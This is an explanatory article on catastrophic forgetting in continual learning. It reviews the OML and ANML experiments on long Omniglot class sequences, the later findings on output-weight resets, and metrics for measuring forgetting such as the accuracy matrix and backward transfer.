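# Testing continual learners on hundreds of classes in sequence: how forgetting grows with length

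## Learning classes one after another, and forgetting them

Continual learning is the part of machine learning that studies how systems learn from a stream of data whose content changes over time. People do this fairly well; a programmer who learns a new language, for example, keeps the old one. But when an artificial neural network trains on something new, it tends to lose what it could do before, quickly and often almost completely. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have looked for ways to avoid it since the late 1980s. A common test is to teach a network to recognise one class of things after another, such as the characters of unfamiliar alphabets, and check at the end whether it still recognises the first. Most such tests stop after a handful of steps. A smaller number of studies continue for hundreds of classes and measure how much of the early material survives and how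 that amount changes as the sequence grows.

### Why training data are usually shuffled

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as an image, and picks one label from a list. In a neural network, the earlier layers turn the image into numbers called features, and the output layer holds one set of weights for each class. The output layer computes a class's score by multiplying each feature by the matching weight and adding up the results. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the classifier predicts the most probable class.

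Training adjusts a model's weights through many small corrections called gradient steps. For each example or small batch of examples, a loss function measures how far the model's predicted probability of the right label falls below one, and every weight moves slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

A gradient step improves the network on the current examples but can make it worse on others. This does little harm when examples arrive in random order, because the next few will come from other classes and undo most of the damage. Ordinary training therefore shuffles the data and usually goes through them many times. *Meta-Learning Representations for Continual Learning* (Javed and White, 2019) describes a continual learner's input as a single, unshuffled trajectory of correlated samples, in which all the images of the first class come first, then all those of the second, and so on.

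### Three classes and a shared output layer

The gradient for a softmax output layer, written out in *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (Mai, Li and colleagues, 2021), shows what goes wrong. Each training step adds (1 − p) times the example's features to the weights of the correct class, where p is the probability the network gave that class. For every other class, it subtracts that class's own p times the same features. A learning rate scales both changes. In many networks the features are never negative, so each example raises the score of its own class and lowers the scores of all the others.

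A toy network has three classes, A, B and C, and four features. One feature equals 1 for every image ("there is ink on the page"). Each of the other three equals 1 only for images of a different class. After successful training on A and B, an image of A scores 2 for A and 0 for B and C, and an image of B scores 2 for B and 0 for A and C. C is still unlearned, and its weights are zero. The network then trains only on images of C, with a learning rate of 1.

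The first image of C scores 0 for every class, so each class gets a probability of one third. C's weights on the two active features rise by two thirds, and those of A and B fall by one third. One of those features is the ink, which images of A also have. An image of A now scores 1.67 for A and 0.67 for C, so A's lead over C has halved from 2 to 1 after one step. Later steps are smaller, because the network already gives C a fairly high probability, but they change the weights in the same direction. After nine images of C, the network labels images of both A and B as C.

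The weight from A's own feature to A's score is still exactly 2, so nothing specific to A has been lost. But the shared feature now raises C's score so much relative to A's that A can no longer score highest. If images of A and B had kept arriving between those of C, they would have pushed that shared weight back.

The survey *Class-incremental learning* (2020) calls this tilt towards the latest classes task-recency bias, and Mai and colleagues regard it as a key cause of forgetting. Some simple methods partly correct it. One is to compute the loss only over the classes present in the current batch, so that training does not push down the scores of absent classes. Another is to drop the output layer at test time and assign each image to the class whose average features are nearest to its own. *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) still lists both among its standard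 tricks. The first fails when classes come strictly one at a time, because a softmax over a single class always gives a probability of one, so the loss is zero and the network learns nothing.

In real networks, unlike in the toy example, the earlier layers also change during training. The features that once separated A from B can therefore drift, and rebalancing the output layer will not restore them.

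### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier learned abilities caused by training on later material. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) trace its history in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues expected the effect to be mild because they thought many small weight changes would mostly cancel out. But McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 showed that simple networks trained on one set of data and then another drastically forgot the first, even after a little training on the second. McCloskey and Cohen chose the word "catastrophic" because people forget much less in comparable circumstances.

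Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a network that forgets one set of data while learning another can learn both when the examples are interleaved. In that case, the forgetting comes from the order of the examples rather than a lack of capacity.

### Whether the learner is told the task

The difficulty of a sequence depends a great deal on what the learner has to do at test time. In class-incremental learning, the learner meets new classes in turn and must then choose among all the classes seen so far, with no hint about which part of the sequence an example came from. In the easier setting, usually called task-incremental learning, the classes come in groups called tasks, and the learner is told which task each test example belongs to. In an example from the supplement to *Three types of incremental learning*, a network first learns cats and chickens, then dogs and ducks. To classify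 a picture of a cat, the network has to choose among all four animals unless it is given the task label, which narrows the choice to cat or chicken.

Besides having fewer options to choose from, a learner that always knows the task can have a separate output layer for each task, so A and C never compete. As van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias note in *Three types of incremental learning* (2022), it can even use a separate network for each task and forget nothing. The remaining difficulties are sharing knowledge between tasks and limiting computation. In the class-incremental setting, the learner must also tell cats from dogs without ever having seen them side by side. This has proved very hard for deep networks, especially when they may not store old examples.

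De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues (2019), in *A continual learning survey*, compared eleven existing methods in the easier setting because the methods could run there without major changes. They agreed with earlier critics that separate output layers hide the true difficulty of the problem. A good score with task labels is therefore weak evidence of how well a learner would do without them.

### Families of remedy

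Most remedies belong to one of four families, and many methods combine them.

- Replay stores some old examples, or trains a second model to generate imitations of them, and mixes them in with the new ones.
- Penalty methods estimate how much each weight matters to earlier classes and add a cost to the loss for moving the important ones. Elastic weight consolidation, the best-known, charges for the squared distance of each weight from its old value, multiplied by its estimated importance.
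- Parameter isolation gives each task weights of its own and freezes them when the task is over.
- Meta-learned representations come from a preliminary round of training whose explicit goal is a network that can later learn in sequence without much forgetting.

Long sequences strain the first three in different ways. As classes accumulate, replay must either keep less data for each one or use more storage. In *Learning to Continually Learn*, Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues (2020) dismissed it as too resource-intensive for many tasks. Van de Ven and colleagues are more hopeful in their 2024 chapter. Keeping a skill seems to take less training than acquiring it, so replaying fairly small amounts may be enough, and they think replay may be necessary for large and complex problems. *MSSR* (2026), which deals with language models fine-tuned on one task after another, calls replay a particularly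 practical solution because it works on the data and leaves the model's design unchanged.

Penalties can hold the old weights roughly in place, but their more basic weakness is that they give the network no example of an old class next to a new one, so they do little to help it distinguish the two. De Lange and colleagues add that a soft penalty may not hold the weights close enough over a long sequence. Parameter isolation does hold them, but the network may have to grow with every task, and most versions need the task label at test time to select which weights to use.

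### Omniglot

Meta-learning needs many classes to train on and others, unseen during training, to test on. Few image collections have enough, which is largely why Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, became so important in this research. It contains 1,623 characters from 50 historical, modern and invented alphabets, with 20 images of each character, each drawn by a different person. There are only 32,460 images, all small and black-and-white. *Contrastive-to-Self-Supervised* (2026) gives their size as 105 by 105 pixels.

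Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum created Omniglot to study how people and machines learn a new concept from a single example, as they explain in *The Omniglot challenge* (2019). They compare it with ImageNet, the photograph collection behind much of the progress in computer vision, which has 1,000 classes with about 1,200 examples each. Omniglot has more classes but only about 20 examples of each. Although they did not design it for continual learning, it suits that use well because a run through hundreds of classes takes only a few thousand gradient steps. However, its images are simple line drawings on a blank background, so success with them is weak evidence that a method will work on photographs.

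### Meta-training and meta-testing

Meta-learning means learning to learn, and its vocabulary is confusing because training and testing each happen at two levels. In the inner loop, an ordinary learner works through some examples. The outer loop adjusts the learner's starting point so that the next inner loop goes better. The outer loop makes these adjustments during meta-training. They stop before meta-testing, when the learner faces new classes. Each period has a training part and a testing part, which makes four phases. The table below gives Beaulieu and colleagues' names for the phases, and its middle columns show what they put into each. They used 963 Omniglot characters for meta-training and held back the other 660, the same split that Javed and White had used.

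| Phase | Characters | Images | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-training training | One practice character | 20 | The learner takes 20 gradient steps on that character alone |
| Meta-training testing | The same character, plus a random sample from all practice characters | 20 + 64 | The error on these images becomes the signal for changing the starting weights |
| Meta-test training | Up to 600 held-back characters, one after another | 15 of each | The learner goes through the sequence, with no further help from the outer loop |
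| Meta-test testing | The characters just learned | The other 5 of each | The final network is scored and nothing in it changes |

In the second phase, the error on the 20 images shows whether the learner has picked up the new character, and the error on the 64 shows what it has forgotten in the process. The outer loop then works backwards through all 20 steps to calculate what change to the starting weights would have lowered both errors, adjusts the weights slightly, and begins again with another character. Beaulieu and colleagues repeated this 20,000 times.

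Each of the 963 practice characters appears about twenty times, so the starting weights could end up containing the answers. Before each round, the training procedure therefore resets the weights leading to the current character's output to random values. The learner then has to learn the character afresh, as it will in meta-testing.

The learner in the table is trained on one character at a time but tested on a sequence of hundreds. Ideally, each training round would use a sequence as long as the one in the test, but backpropagating through thousands of steps takes too much memory and gives unstable gradients. Because the learner has already trained extensively on other handwritten characters, its results are not directly comparable with those of a network that starts from random weights.

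### Why length matters

Standard tests use much shorter sequences. Lou, Fu and Yu (2026) write in *Scaling Continual Learning to 300+ Tasks with Bi-Level Routing Mixture-of-Experts* that earlier class-incremental work was largely limited to 5 to 20 tasks, which leaves it unclear how the methods would behave beyond that. Other recent papers support this. The sequences in *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) have 5, 10 or 20 tasks. One of them divides 100 classes into 20 tasks of five, but the learner is told which task it faces and only ever chooses among five classes. A language-model benchmark named Long Sequence has 15 tasks, according to *Turning Back Without Forgetting* (2026), and the sequences in *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents, have tens of instances. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and reward, *MEAL* (2025)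 presents a 100-task sequence as the first of its kind, to its makers' knowledge.

Suppose each new class reduces the accuracy on every earlier class by one per cent of its current value. In a sequence of 20 classes, the first class ends with 83% of its original accuracy, and the method looks sound. In a sequence of 600, it ends with about 0.25%. The constant rate is only an assumption. The loss might equally slow down once the network has settled, and the first class could then still have nearly 80% of its original accuracy after 600 classes. A test that stops at 20 classes has little power to distinguish these two cases.

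Fixed budgets can also become too small as the number of classes grows. A memory of 1,000 images, for example, can hold 100 images per class for ten classes but fewer than two per class for 600. The final test also gets harder, even for a learner that forgets nothing, because it must choose among 600 classes instead of ten.

Tests are short partly because of a shortage of classes. Lou and colleagues point out that CIFAR-100, one of the most widely used image sets, has only 100, so cutting it into 100 tasks would make each a trivial problem with a single class. This is literally true for their own method, because its loss compares only the classes within the current task, and a single class leaves nothing to compare. A network whose classes all share an output layer can be trained on one class at a time, but this arrangement also ruined A and B in the toy network. Javed and White used it on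 Omniglot for sequences of 200 classes, and Beaulieu and colleagues used it for sequences of 600.

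## The Omniglot experiments with 200 and 600 classes

Javed and White published their experiment in 2019, and Beaulieu and colleagues published theirs in 2020. In both experiments, the network learns the test characters by ordinary gradient steps, without stored examples, penalties or task labels. Beaulieu and colleagues knew of only one earlier attempt at more than 200 tasks, which had 500 tasks and gave the learner the task label.

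The main accuracies have since proved reliable, but the explanations for them have proved less so. A bug had lowered the 2019 method's performance, and a step that Javed and White considered optional accounts for much of the improvement in both experiments.

### The OML objective

Javed and White's method is now usually called OML, for Online-aware Meta-Learning. Its network has six convolutional layers, which scan small filters across an image x and turn it into a list of 2,304 features, written φ(x). Two further layers, called the head, turn the features into class scores. Both parts change during meta-training, but only the head learns during the test sequence. The convolutional layers stay frozen, so an image has the same features after 200 classes as it had at the start.

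Freezing the features prevents them from drifting, but they must then work for characters the network has never seen and for a head that learns those characters in sequence. Ordinary pre-training on shuffled batches of the practice characters produces features that tell characters apart, but does not optimise them for sequential learning.

Javed and White therefore judge the features by how the network performs after some sequential learning. Write θ for the weights of the convolutional layers and W for those of the head. The head takes one gradient step on each of the 20 images of a practice character:

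W_j = W_{j−1} − β × (gradient of the loss on image j with respect to W_{j−1}), for j = 1 to 20

Here β is the learning rate. The OML objective is the loss of the resulting network, with weights θ and W_20, on a batch containing the character just learned and a random sample of practice images. Every step used features that depend on θ, so W_20 also depends on θ. The outer loop can therefore adjust both θ and the head's starting weights by differentiating back through the 20 steps.

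Javed and White could differentiate through a whole practice sequence of 400 steps on a smaller problem, with ten sine waves to learn in turn, but doing this for Omniglot was too computationally demanding.

A head with only one layer makes it easier to see what the objective favours. As in the toy network with classes A, B and C, a step on a new image x adds β(1 − p)φ(x) to the weights of the correct class. That changes the same class's score on an older image z by

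β(1 − p) × φ(x)·φ(z)

where the dot product φ(x)·φ(z) multiplies the two images' features pair by pair and adds up the results. If no feature is active for both images, the product is zero and learning x leaves the scores of z alone. If x and z show the same character, a large product is useful, because learning from one drawing then helps with the other. The outer loop can therefore lower its loss by making different characters overlap less while drawings of the same character continue to overlap.

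Javed and White's features fit this account. On average, an image activated 3.8% of the features in the OML network, compared with 38% in a network with ordinary pre-training, although the OML objective includes no reward for sparsity. If each image's active features were random, two images would share about three active features in the OML network and about 330 in the pre-trained one.

But sparsity alone was not enough. Javed and White also tested SR-NN, a method that trains directly for sparse features, and it forgot noticeably more than OML. When they raised its sparsity to a level similar to OML's, about 14% of its features never responded to any image, while OML had no such dead features.

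They also tried letting every layer change during the practice rounds, as earlier meta-learning methods had done, but this worked poorly. Their explanation is that gradient descent on a run of similar images greedily changes the early layers to suit those images, which disrupts the later layers that depend on them. Accuracy depended on the head's starting weights as well as the frozen features. It was noticeably lower when the head began the test sequence from random weights instead of those found by the outer loop.

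### Results up to 200 classes

Javed and White tested on characters drawn from the 660 they had held back. They trained the head on 15 images of each character, one at a time and once each, so a sequence of 200 classes took 3,000 gradient steps. They averaged the results over 50 runs. When re-tested on these training images, which measures forgetting, the OML learner was nearly perfect even after 200 classes. Its accuracy was lower on the five held-out images of each character, which Javed and White attributed mainly to having so few training images.

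They gave exact held-out accuracies for two shorter sequences, one of 50 classes presented one at a time and one of 100 classes in 20 groups of five.

| Starting point | 50 classes, in sequence | 50 classes, shuffled | 100 classes, in sequence | 100 classes, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OML features, frozen | 64.7% | 75.1% | 55.3% | 67.0% |
| Ordinary pre-trained features, frozen | 21.2% | 54.3% | 11.8% | 46.0% |
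| Ordinary pre-trained network, every layer free to learn | 4.6% | 54.0% | 1.4% | 48.0% |

Even with the data shuffled, OML features scored about 20 points higher than ordinary ones. Part of OML's advantage is therefore that it learns better from 15 images, which has nothing to do with forgetting. The rest appears only when the classes come in order, where OML loses 10 to 12 points and the ordinary pre-trained network loses almost all of its accuracy.

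A loss of ten points at 50 classes is hard to reconcile with Javed and White's description of "little to no forgetting" over 200. They based that description mostly on the re-test of training images, which a network can still label correctly after it has forgotten too much about a class to recognize new drawings of it.

With a memory of 200 images, the best replay method raised OML's accuracy on the 50 classes from 64.7% to 76.0%. Elastic weight consolidation, the penalty method, made almost no difference (64.4%).

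### ANML's gate

Beaulieu and colleagues kept the OML objective and the practice procedure but changed the network. Their method, A Neuromodulated Meta-Learning Algorithm (ANML), is named after neuromodulation, the processes by which the brain turns activity and learning up or down in particular circuits. A prediction network, with three convolutional layers and a single output layer, classifies each image. A second, neuromodulatory network of about the same shape receives the same image and produces a number between 0 and 1 for each feature of the prediction network. The prediction network multiplies each feature by its number before the output layer, so this gate can weaken or silence a feature but not strengthen it.

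The toy network shows why this might help. One training step on C cut A's lead from 2 to 1 through the ink feature that the two classes share. If a gate had halved the ink feature for every image, the step on C would have changed the ink weights half as much, and those weights would also have counted half as much on an image of A. A's lead would then have fallen only a quarter as much, from 2 to 1.75.

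Beaulieu and colleagues consider both halves of this effect important, because they argue that protecting old weights from change is not enough. They point out that a brain might store chess and cycling in separate circuits and never overwrite either, but it would do both badly if the two circuits drove the muscles at once.

Measurements by Beaulieu and colleagues suggest that the gate is useful. About 53% of the prediction network's features were active before gating and 5.9% after it. The team also classified held-out images of new characters by finding the five training images with the most similar features. Accuracy was 57% with the features before gating and 81.1% with those after it. The gate's output alone identified 70.9% of the images, so the neuromodulatory network had clearly learned to tell unfamiliar characters apart. But these figures all come from networks trained with a gate,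 and a network trained without one might learn equally good features.

ANML and OML also train different sets of weights. In the practice rounds, ANML's inner loop trains the whole prediction network but not the gate. In the test sequence, ANML trains only the output layer, which holds about 2 million of its 6 million weights, while OML trains its two-layer head, which holds about 3 million. To check whether ANML was ahead only because it changed fewer weights, Beaulieu and colleagues added a version of OML that tunes only the last layer, with about 1 million weights.

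### The test with 600 classes

Beaulieu and colleagues tested every method on sequences of 10, 50, 75, 100, 150, 200, 300, 400, 500 and 600 classes. They prepared ten networks for each method and ran each one through ten sequences, choosing the characters from the 660 and their order at random.

Each character again had 15 training images, so a sequence of 600 classes took 9,000 steps, 8,985 of them after the last image of the first character. Beaulieu and colleagues then tested the final network on all 9,000 training images and on 3,000 new ones, five per character. Random guessing would be correct one time in 600.

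The table gives held-out accuracies after 600 classes. It includes shuffled controls trained on the same images in random order, either once or 20 times.

| Learner | In sequence, one pass | Shuffled, one pass | Shuffled, 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANML | 63.8% | 71% | 75.4% |
| OML, tuning one layer | 44.2% | below 63.8% | below 75.4% |
| OML, tuning two layers | 18.2% | below 63.8% | below 75.4% |
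| Ordinary pre-training | about 1% or less | below 63.8% | 48.7% |
| Random starting weights | about 1% or less | below 63.8% | 61.8% |

The two ordinary learners forgot nearly everything. On the training re-test, the network with random starting weights already scored below 3% at 50 classes, and the pre-trained network scored below 3% from 400 classes on. The pre-trained network was trained on 1.68 million practice images, as many as ANML, so earlier training on handwritten characters was not enough to prevent forgetting.

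ANML's 63.8% compares well with the results on shuffled data. After 20 passes over shuffled data, the network that started from random weights labelled 99.3% of its training images correctly but only 61.8% of the new ones. It had overfitted the 15 drawings of each character, so more training would not have helped much. ANML reached only 75.4% under the same conditions. Most of ANML's shortfall from 100% therefore comes from the shortage of images and the number of characters to choose from, and about seven points come from the order. Beaulieu and colleagues could not explain why ANML also beat the other methods on shuffled data.

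Which version of OML did better depended on the length of the sequence. On held-out images, tuning both layers of the head was better for sequences of up to 150 classes, and tuning one layer was better from 300 classes on. The training re-test showed the same reversal, with two layers ahead up to 200 classes. A test that stopped at 150 classes would therefore have favored the two-layer version, which was 26 points behind at 600. Beaulieu and colleagues did not test why this happens. A plausible reason is that tuning the extra layer helps the head fit each new character but also keeps changing the inputs to the output layer, so that old output weights gradually stop matching them. Over a short sequence, the better fit would outweigh this mismatch.

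### Letting the frozen layers learn

In the main experiment, most of ANML's weights and about half of OML's were frozen during the test sequence. Beaulieu and colleagues repeated the test with some or all of the frozen layers free to learn, to find out how much the results depended on freezing.

Unfreezing only the last convolutional layer of OML cut its held-out accuracy at 600 classes from 18.2% to below 1%, no better than a network that had never trained on characters before. ANML lost about half of its accuracy, scoring 31.5% with the whole prediction network unfrozen and the gate still frozen, and 24.7% when the last layer of the gate could also learn. With no frozen weights, ANML did better than ordinary OML only on sequences of up to about 100 classes.

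Beaulieu and colleagues found this encouraging, because a learner that meets very different material may need to change throughout its network, and ANML could do so without forgetting everything. That is fair as a comparison with OML, but the result at 600 classes clearly depends on freezing. The experiment shows that an output layer can learn 600 characters in a row when it sits on fixed features that already suit them. Training the whole network on 600 classes in a row is harder, and the best score there was 31.5%.

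### The OML bug

Javed and White later fixed a bug in their code that had produced incorrect meta-gradients, the signals the outer loop uses to adjust the starting weights. They describe the fix in a note in their GitHub repository, dated 5 July 2020 in the copy at Ecosyste.ms. They write that it significantly improved the results on Omniglot and made the method less sensitive to its settings. They also write that with a one-layer head, an idea they credit to Beaulieu and colleagues, OML now matches ANML without any neuromodulatory layers.

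Beaulieu and colleagues thanked Javed for supplying the OML code, and their paper came out before the fix. Their OML scores of 18.2% and 44.2% therefore probably come from the faulty version and understate the method's performance. The comparison between OML and ANML no longer supports the claim that gating is better. Beaulieu and colleagues also noticed that OML forgot more than ANML even though its features were sparser, and concluded that something besides sparsity must affect forgetting. The bug weakens that conclusion because it could account for part of the difference.

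The note reports the effects of the bug fix and the one-layer head together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to OML's improvement. In *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023) accepted the repository's report and chose OML over ANML as their main comparison, but did not repeat the 600-class test.

### Resetting the output weights

Frati, Traft and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence in *Reset It and Forget It*. Three of the four researchers had also worked on ANML. Their rebuilt version reached 67% accuracy at 600 classes, compared with 63.8% for the original, and removing the gate did not change its accuracy. According to them, neither the gate nor OML's rule that some layers learn only in the outer loop explains the success of these methods.

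They then removed the random reset of a character's output weights before each practice round, a step in both OML and ANML that had attracted much less attention. Javed and White had introduced the resets to keep the inner loop's gradients from dying out once the network knew all the practice characters, but remarked in an appendix that the method learned comparable features without them. When Frati and colleagues left out the resets, however, ANML fell from 67.0% to 41.5%.

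They also tested the resets with simpler kinds of preparation. One was ordinary pre-training on shuffled batches, with the entire output layer reset at regular intervals. In another, the network alternated between 20 steps on a single character and one step on a mixed batch, as in OML, but the outer loop did not differentiate through the 20 steps. Training continued from the current weights. This takes far less computation because it needs only ordinary gradients.

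The table shows held-out accuracies after 600 characters in sequence, each averaged over 30 runs. The first two columns are for the usual test, in which only the output layer learns, and the other two are for networks in which every layer could learn.

| Preparation on the practice characters | Output layer only, no resets | Output layer only, resets | All layers free, no resets | All layers free, resets |
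|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled batches | 42.0% | 56.4% | 20.3% | 32.3% |
| Alternating, ordinary gradients | 42.6% | 57.0% | 28.5% | 35.2% |
| Alternating, meta-gradients | 42.2% | 67.6% | 28.3% | 40.3% |
| ANML | 41.5% | 67.0% | not reported | 25.3% |

Without resets, every kind of preparation ended at about 42% in the usual test, so differentiating through the learning process gave no benefit. With resets, ordinary pre-training rose to 56.4%, well above the meta-learned networks without resets.

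Frati and colleagues correctly conclude that the resets account for most of the improvement. Of the 25 points between the worst and the best preparation, resets alone add about 14, and combining them with meta-gradients adds about 11 more. The paper therefore does not show that meta-learning is unnecessary on Omniglot.

The proposed explanation is that after a reset, the earlier layers receive gradients that indicate how their features should have been different to help an output layer with fresh random weights. Over thousands of resets, the features come to suit such an output layer. The network is in the same position when a new character appears in the test sequence.

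If this is correct, resets should help with new characters even when they are not presented in sequence, and they do. Frati and colleagues trained all layers of their networks on the 600 test characters in shuffled order for five passes. Networks that had practised with resets reached about 78%, and those that had practised without them reached about 69%. Meta-gradients made no difference here. So a good part of what looked like resistance to forgetting was a general ability to learn new characters from a few drawings, which may also answer the question that Beaulieu and colleagues left open. The extra 11 points from meta-gradients appeared only in sequential training, so they are more likely to reflect a real reduction in forgetting. The comparison is imperfect because the shuffled training updated every layer and made five passes instead of one.

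Accuracy on the practice characters was a poor predictor of accuracy after learning new characters in sequence. Alternating training with meta-gradients but no resets scored 61.9% on new images of the practice characters, as did alternating training with resets but no meta-gradients. After 600 new characters in sequence, the two kinds of network differed in accuracy by 15 points.

Beaulieu and colleagues reported that an ordinary pre-trained network retained almost nothing after 600 classes, but Frati and colleagues later got 42.0% from one. Both networks trained on shuffled practice characters and then saw each of 15 images once, in sequence. The earlier control used OML's layout, with six convolutional layers and a trainable head of two layers, while the later one had three convolutional layers, a normalisation step after each, and a single trainable layer. Neither group isolated which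 difference matters most. The trainable head is a likely cause, since OML itself did much better at 600 classes when only one layer could learn. The near-zero control made the benefit of meta-learning look much larger than it was. Compared with the stronger control, meta-learning raises the result from 42% to 67%.

### Beyond familiar characters

All the results so far come from networks trained beforehand on characters from the same collection as the test characters. Beaulieu and colleagues acknowledged that each of their tasks was simple and that they did not yet know how ANML would perform on test material that differed from its training material.

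The pattern changes with photographs. Frati and colleagues repeated their comparison on Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes of photographs, using 20 new classes in sequence with 30 training images of each. Resets hardly helped ordinary pre-training, raising accuracy from 6.3% to 7.3%, where guessing would give 5%. The best preparation was alternating training with resets and ordinary gradients, which reached 30.2%. Adding meta-gradients lowered this to 23.3%. Preparation on single classes in turn seems to matter much more here than it did on Omniglot. Forgetting explains only part of the low scores, since networks trained on the same photographs in shuffled order reached only 33% to 38%.

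OML may perform poorly when the handwriting differs from what it was trained on. Irie and colleagues took the public OML model, which had been trained on Omniglot, and taught it the ten digits of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten numerals, in five successive pairs. It then had to choose among all ten. A learner that remembers only the last pair scores about 20% on this test, and plain gradient descent scored 19.5%. OML scored 24.9%, or 34.2% after they also tuned the number of training steps.

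They were somewhat surprised, because networks usually transfer well from Omniglot to MNIST when they do not have to learn in sequence. They suggest that the model may be too closely tuned to its own benchmarks, or that its frozen features may not suit the digits. Training on Omniglot cannot be the whole problem, since Generative Meta-Continual Learning, another method meta-trained on Omniglot, scored 79.0% on the same five pairs of digits.

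## What re-testing on the training data measures

In ordinary machine learning, a high score on the training data is weak evidence that a model has learned anything useful. A large network can fit its training examples almost perfectly and still fail on new ones, so researchers test it on held-out examples. But a network in ordinary training has trained on every example many times, and recently. In a sequence of 600 characters, an image of the first character gets one training step, followed by almost 9,000 steps on other images. If the network could label that image at the time but cannot at the end, later training has caused it to forget.

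Javed and White argue that re-testing on the training data measures forgetting, while a held-out test mixes forgetting with poor generalisation. A network may mislabel a new drawing of an old character because later training damaged what it had learned, or because 15 drawings were too few for it to learn the character well. The second explanation mostly doesn't apply to a training image.

Javed and White also separated the two causes by comparing OML with a second set of meta-learned features, MAML-Rep. These came from practice rounds in which the learner took each step on a whole batch of images, instead of one image at a time as in OML. Classifiers trained on the test characters in shuffled order, for five passes, did about equally well with either set of features. When the characters came in sequence, OML was clearly better. Since the two generalise about equally, OML's lead in sequence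 must come mostly from forgetting less.

However, the re-test can miss some forgetting. In the toy network, one training step on C cut A's lead on an ordinary image from 2 to 1. Suppose a fainter drawing of A activates A's own feature at 0.4 instead of 1. Before the step, this drawing scores 0.8 for A and 0 for C, so the network labels it correctly. After the step, it scores 0.47 for A and 0.67 for C, so the network mislabels it. The re-test shows no forgetting, because the network still labels the training images of A correctly. Part of the gap between the two tests at the end of a long sequence can therefore come from forgetting that has not yet affected the training images, rather than from poor generalisation. This may have happened with OML.

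### Low scores without forgetting

The argument also assumes that the learner could label every training example correctly at some point, which may be false. Suppose two learners train on 100 classes in sequence, and both label 40% of the training images correctly at the end. The first, whose learning rate is too low, got only 40% of each class's images right just after training on that class, and has forgotten none of them. The second got every image right just after training on each class, but its accuracy has since fallen by 60 points. The final re-test gives both the same score, even though the first learner's weights need to change more during training and the second's need more protection from later changes.

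To tell them apart, one has to test each class just after training on it as well as at the end.

### The accuracy matrix

In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) proposed testing the learner on every task after it trains on each one, and recording the results as a new row in an accuracy matrix. The entry R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. They used held-out examples, but the same matrix works for training examples. The invented matrix below is for three classes learned one at a time, where the learner may answer with any of the three from the start.

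| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on class 1 | 70% | | |
| After training on class 2 | 80% | 90% | |
| After training on class 3 | 50% | 70% | 90% |

The diagonal (70%, 90%, 90%) holds the accuracy on each class just after training on it. The last row holds the accuracy on each class after all the training. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also fill in the entries above the diagonal, testing on tasks the model hasn't trained on yet, to see whether earlier learning helps with them.

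Average accuracy is the mean of the last row. With T classes,

average accuracy = (1/T) × sum over all j of R(T, j)

which gives (50 + 70 + 90) / 3 = 70%.

Backward transfer is the average change on each earlier class between its diagonal entry and the last row:

backward transfer = (1/(T − 1)) × sum over j < T of [R(T, j) − R(j, j)]

Accuracy fell from 70% to 50% on class 1 and from 90% to 70% on class 2, so backward transfer is −20 points. A positive value would mean that later learning had improved accuracy on the earlier classes.

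Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, preferred to compare the last row with the best accuracy the learner had ever reached on the class:

forgetting of class j = (highest R(l, j) for any l < T) − R(T, j)

Class 1's accuracy peaked at 80%, after training on class 2, so its forgetting is 30 points. Class 2's forgetting is 20 points, so the average is 25. Chaudhry and colleagues measured forgetting from the peak because backward transfer compares only the diagonal with the last row, and so misses the ten points that class 1 gained and then lost.

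When forgetting is measured as the drop from a class's best earlier accuracy, it can grow with the number of tests even if nothing else changes. With five held-out images per class, accuracy moves in steps of 20 points, so the best of several hundred readings is likely to be high by chance.

One of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments produced a real pair of learners much like the two invented ones. The experiment had 20 tasks, each with the ten handwritten digits rotated by a different angle, and 1,000 training examples per task.

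| Learner | Passes over each task | Average accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate small network for each task | 1 | 56% | 0 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 1 | 55% | −19 points |
| One ordinary network | 1 | 53% | −8 points |
| One ordinary network | 5 | 43% | −40 points |

The separate networks could not forget, but each had only a twentieth of the usual hidden units and had learned its task poorly. Elastic weight consolidation ended at almost the same accuracy after losing 19 points.

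The two rows for the ordinary network show why backward transfer can mislead when read alone. Adding the lost accuracy back to the final accuracy suggests that the network scored roughly 60% on each new task after one pass and roughly 80% after five. It forgot less with one pass partly because it had learned less.

Chaudhry and colleagues therefore also measured failure to learn, which they called intransigence. They trained a reference model on all the data so far, then subtracted the learner's accuracy on the newest task, measured right after it trained on that task, from the reference model's accuracy on the same task. A learner whose weights barely change has low forgetting and high intransigence. In a long run, intransigence can also rise because the learner becomes less able to learn new material, which is called loss of plasticity.

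When classes come strictly one at a time, though, high accuracy on the diagonal doesn't show that a learner can tell the classes apart. After nine images of C, the toy network labels everything as C. Its accuracy on C is 100%, as it would be for a program that always answers with the latest class. Such a program would even have negative intransigence, which Chaudhry and colleagues interpret as a benefit from earlier learning. The shuffled control is better evidence that a learner can learn the classes, because it requires the learner to distinguish all of them at once. ANML's shuffled control is informative for this reason, although Beaulieu and colleagues tested only the final network.

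Even with a good control, testing only at the end doesn't show how accuracy changed along the way. The learner may have forgotten a class gradually over 500 later classes, lost it as soon as the next one arrived, or lost it and then recovered it. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest adding rows within tasks, up to one for every training example, so that each column becomes a learning curve. Few studies of hundreds of classes could run that many re-tests, but a few intermediate rows would be enough to distinguish sudden loss from gradual loss.

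### Learners that store their examples

A program that saves every training image with its label can look up each image in the re-test and score 100% after any number of classes, but it can only guess the labels of new drawings. The re-test measures forgetting only if the learner has to keep what it learned in its weights.

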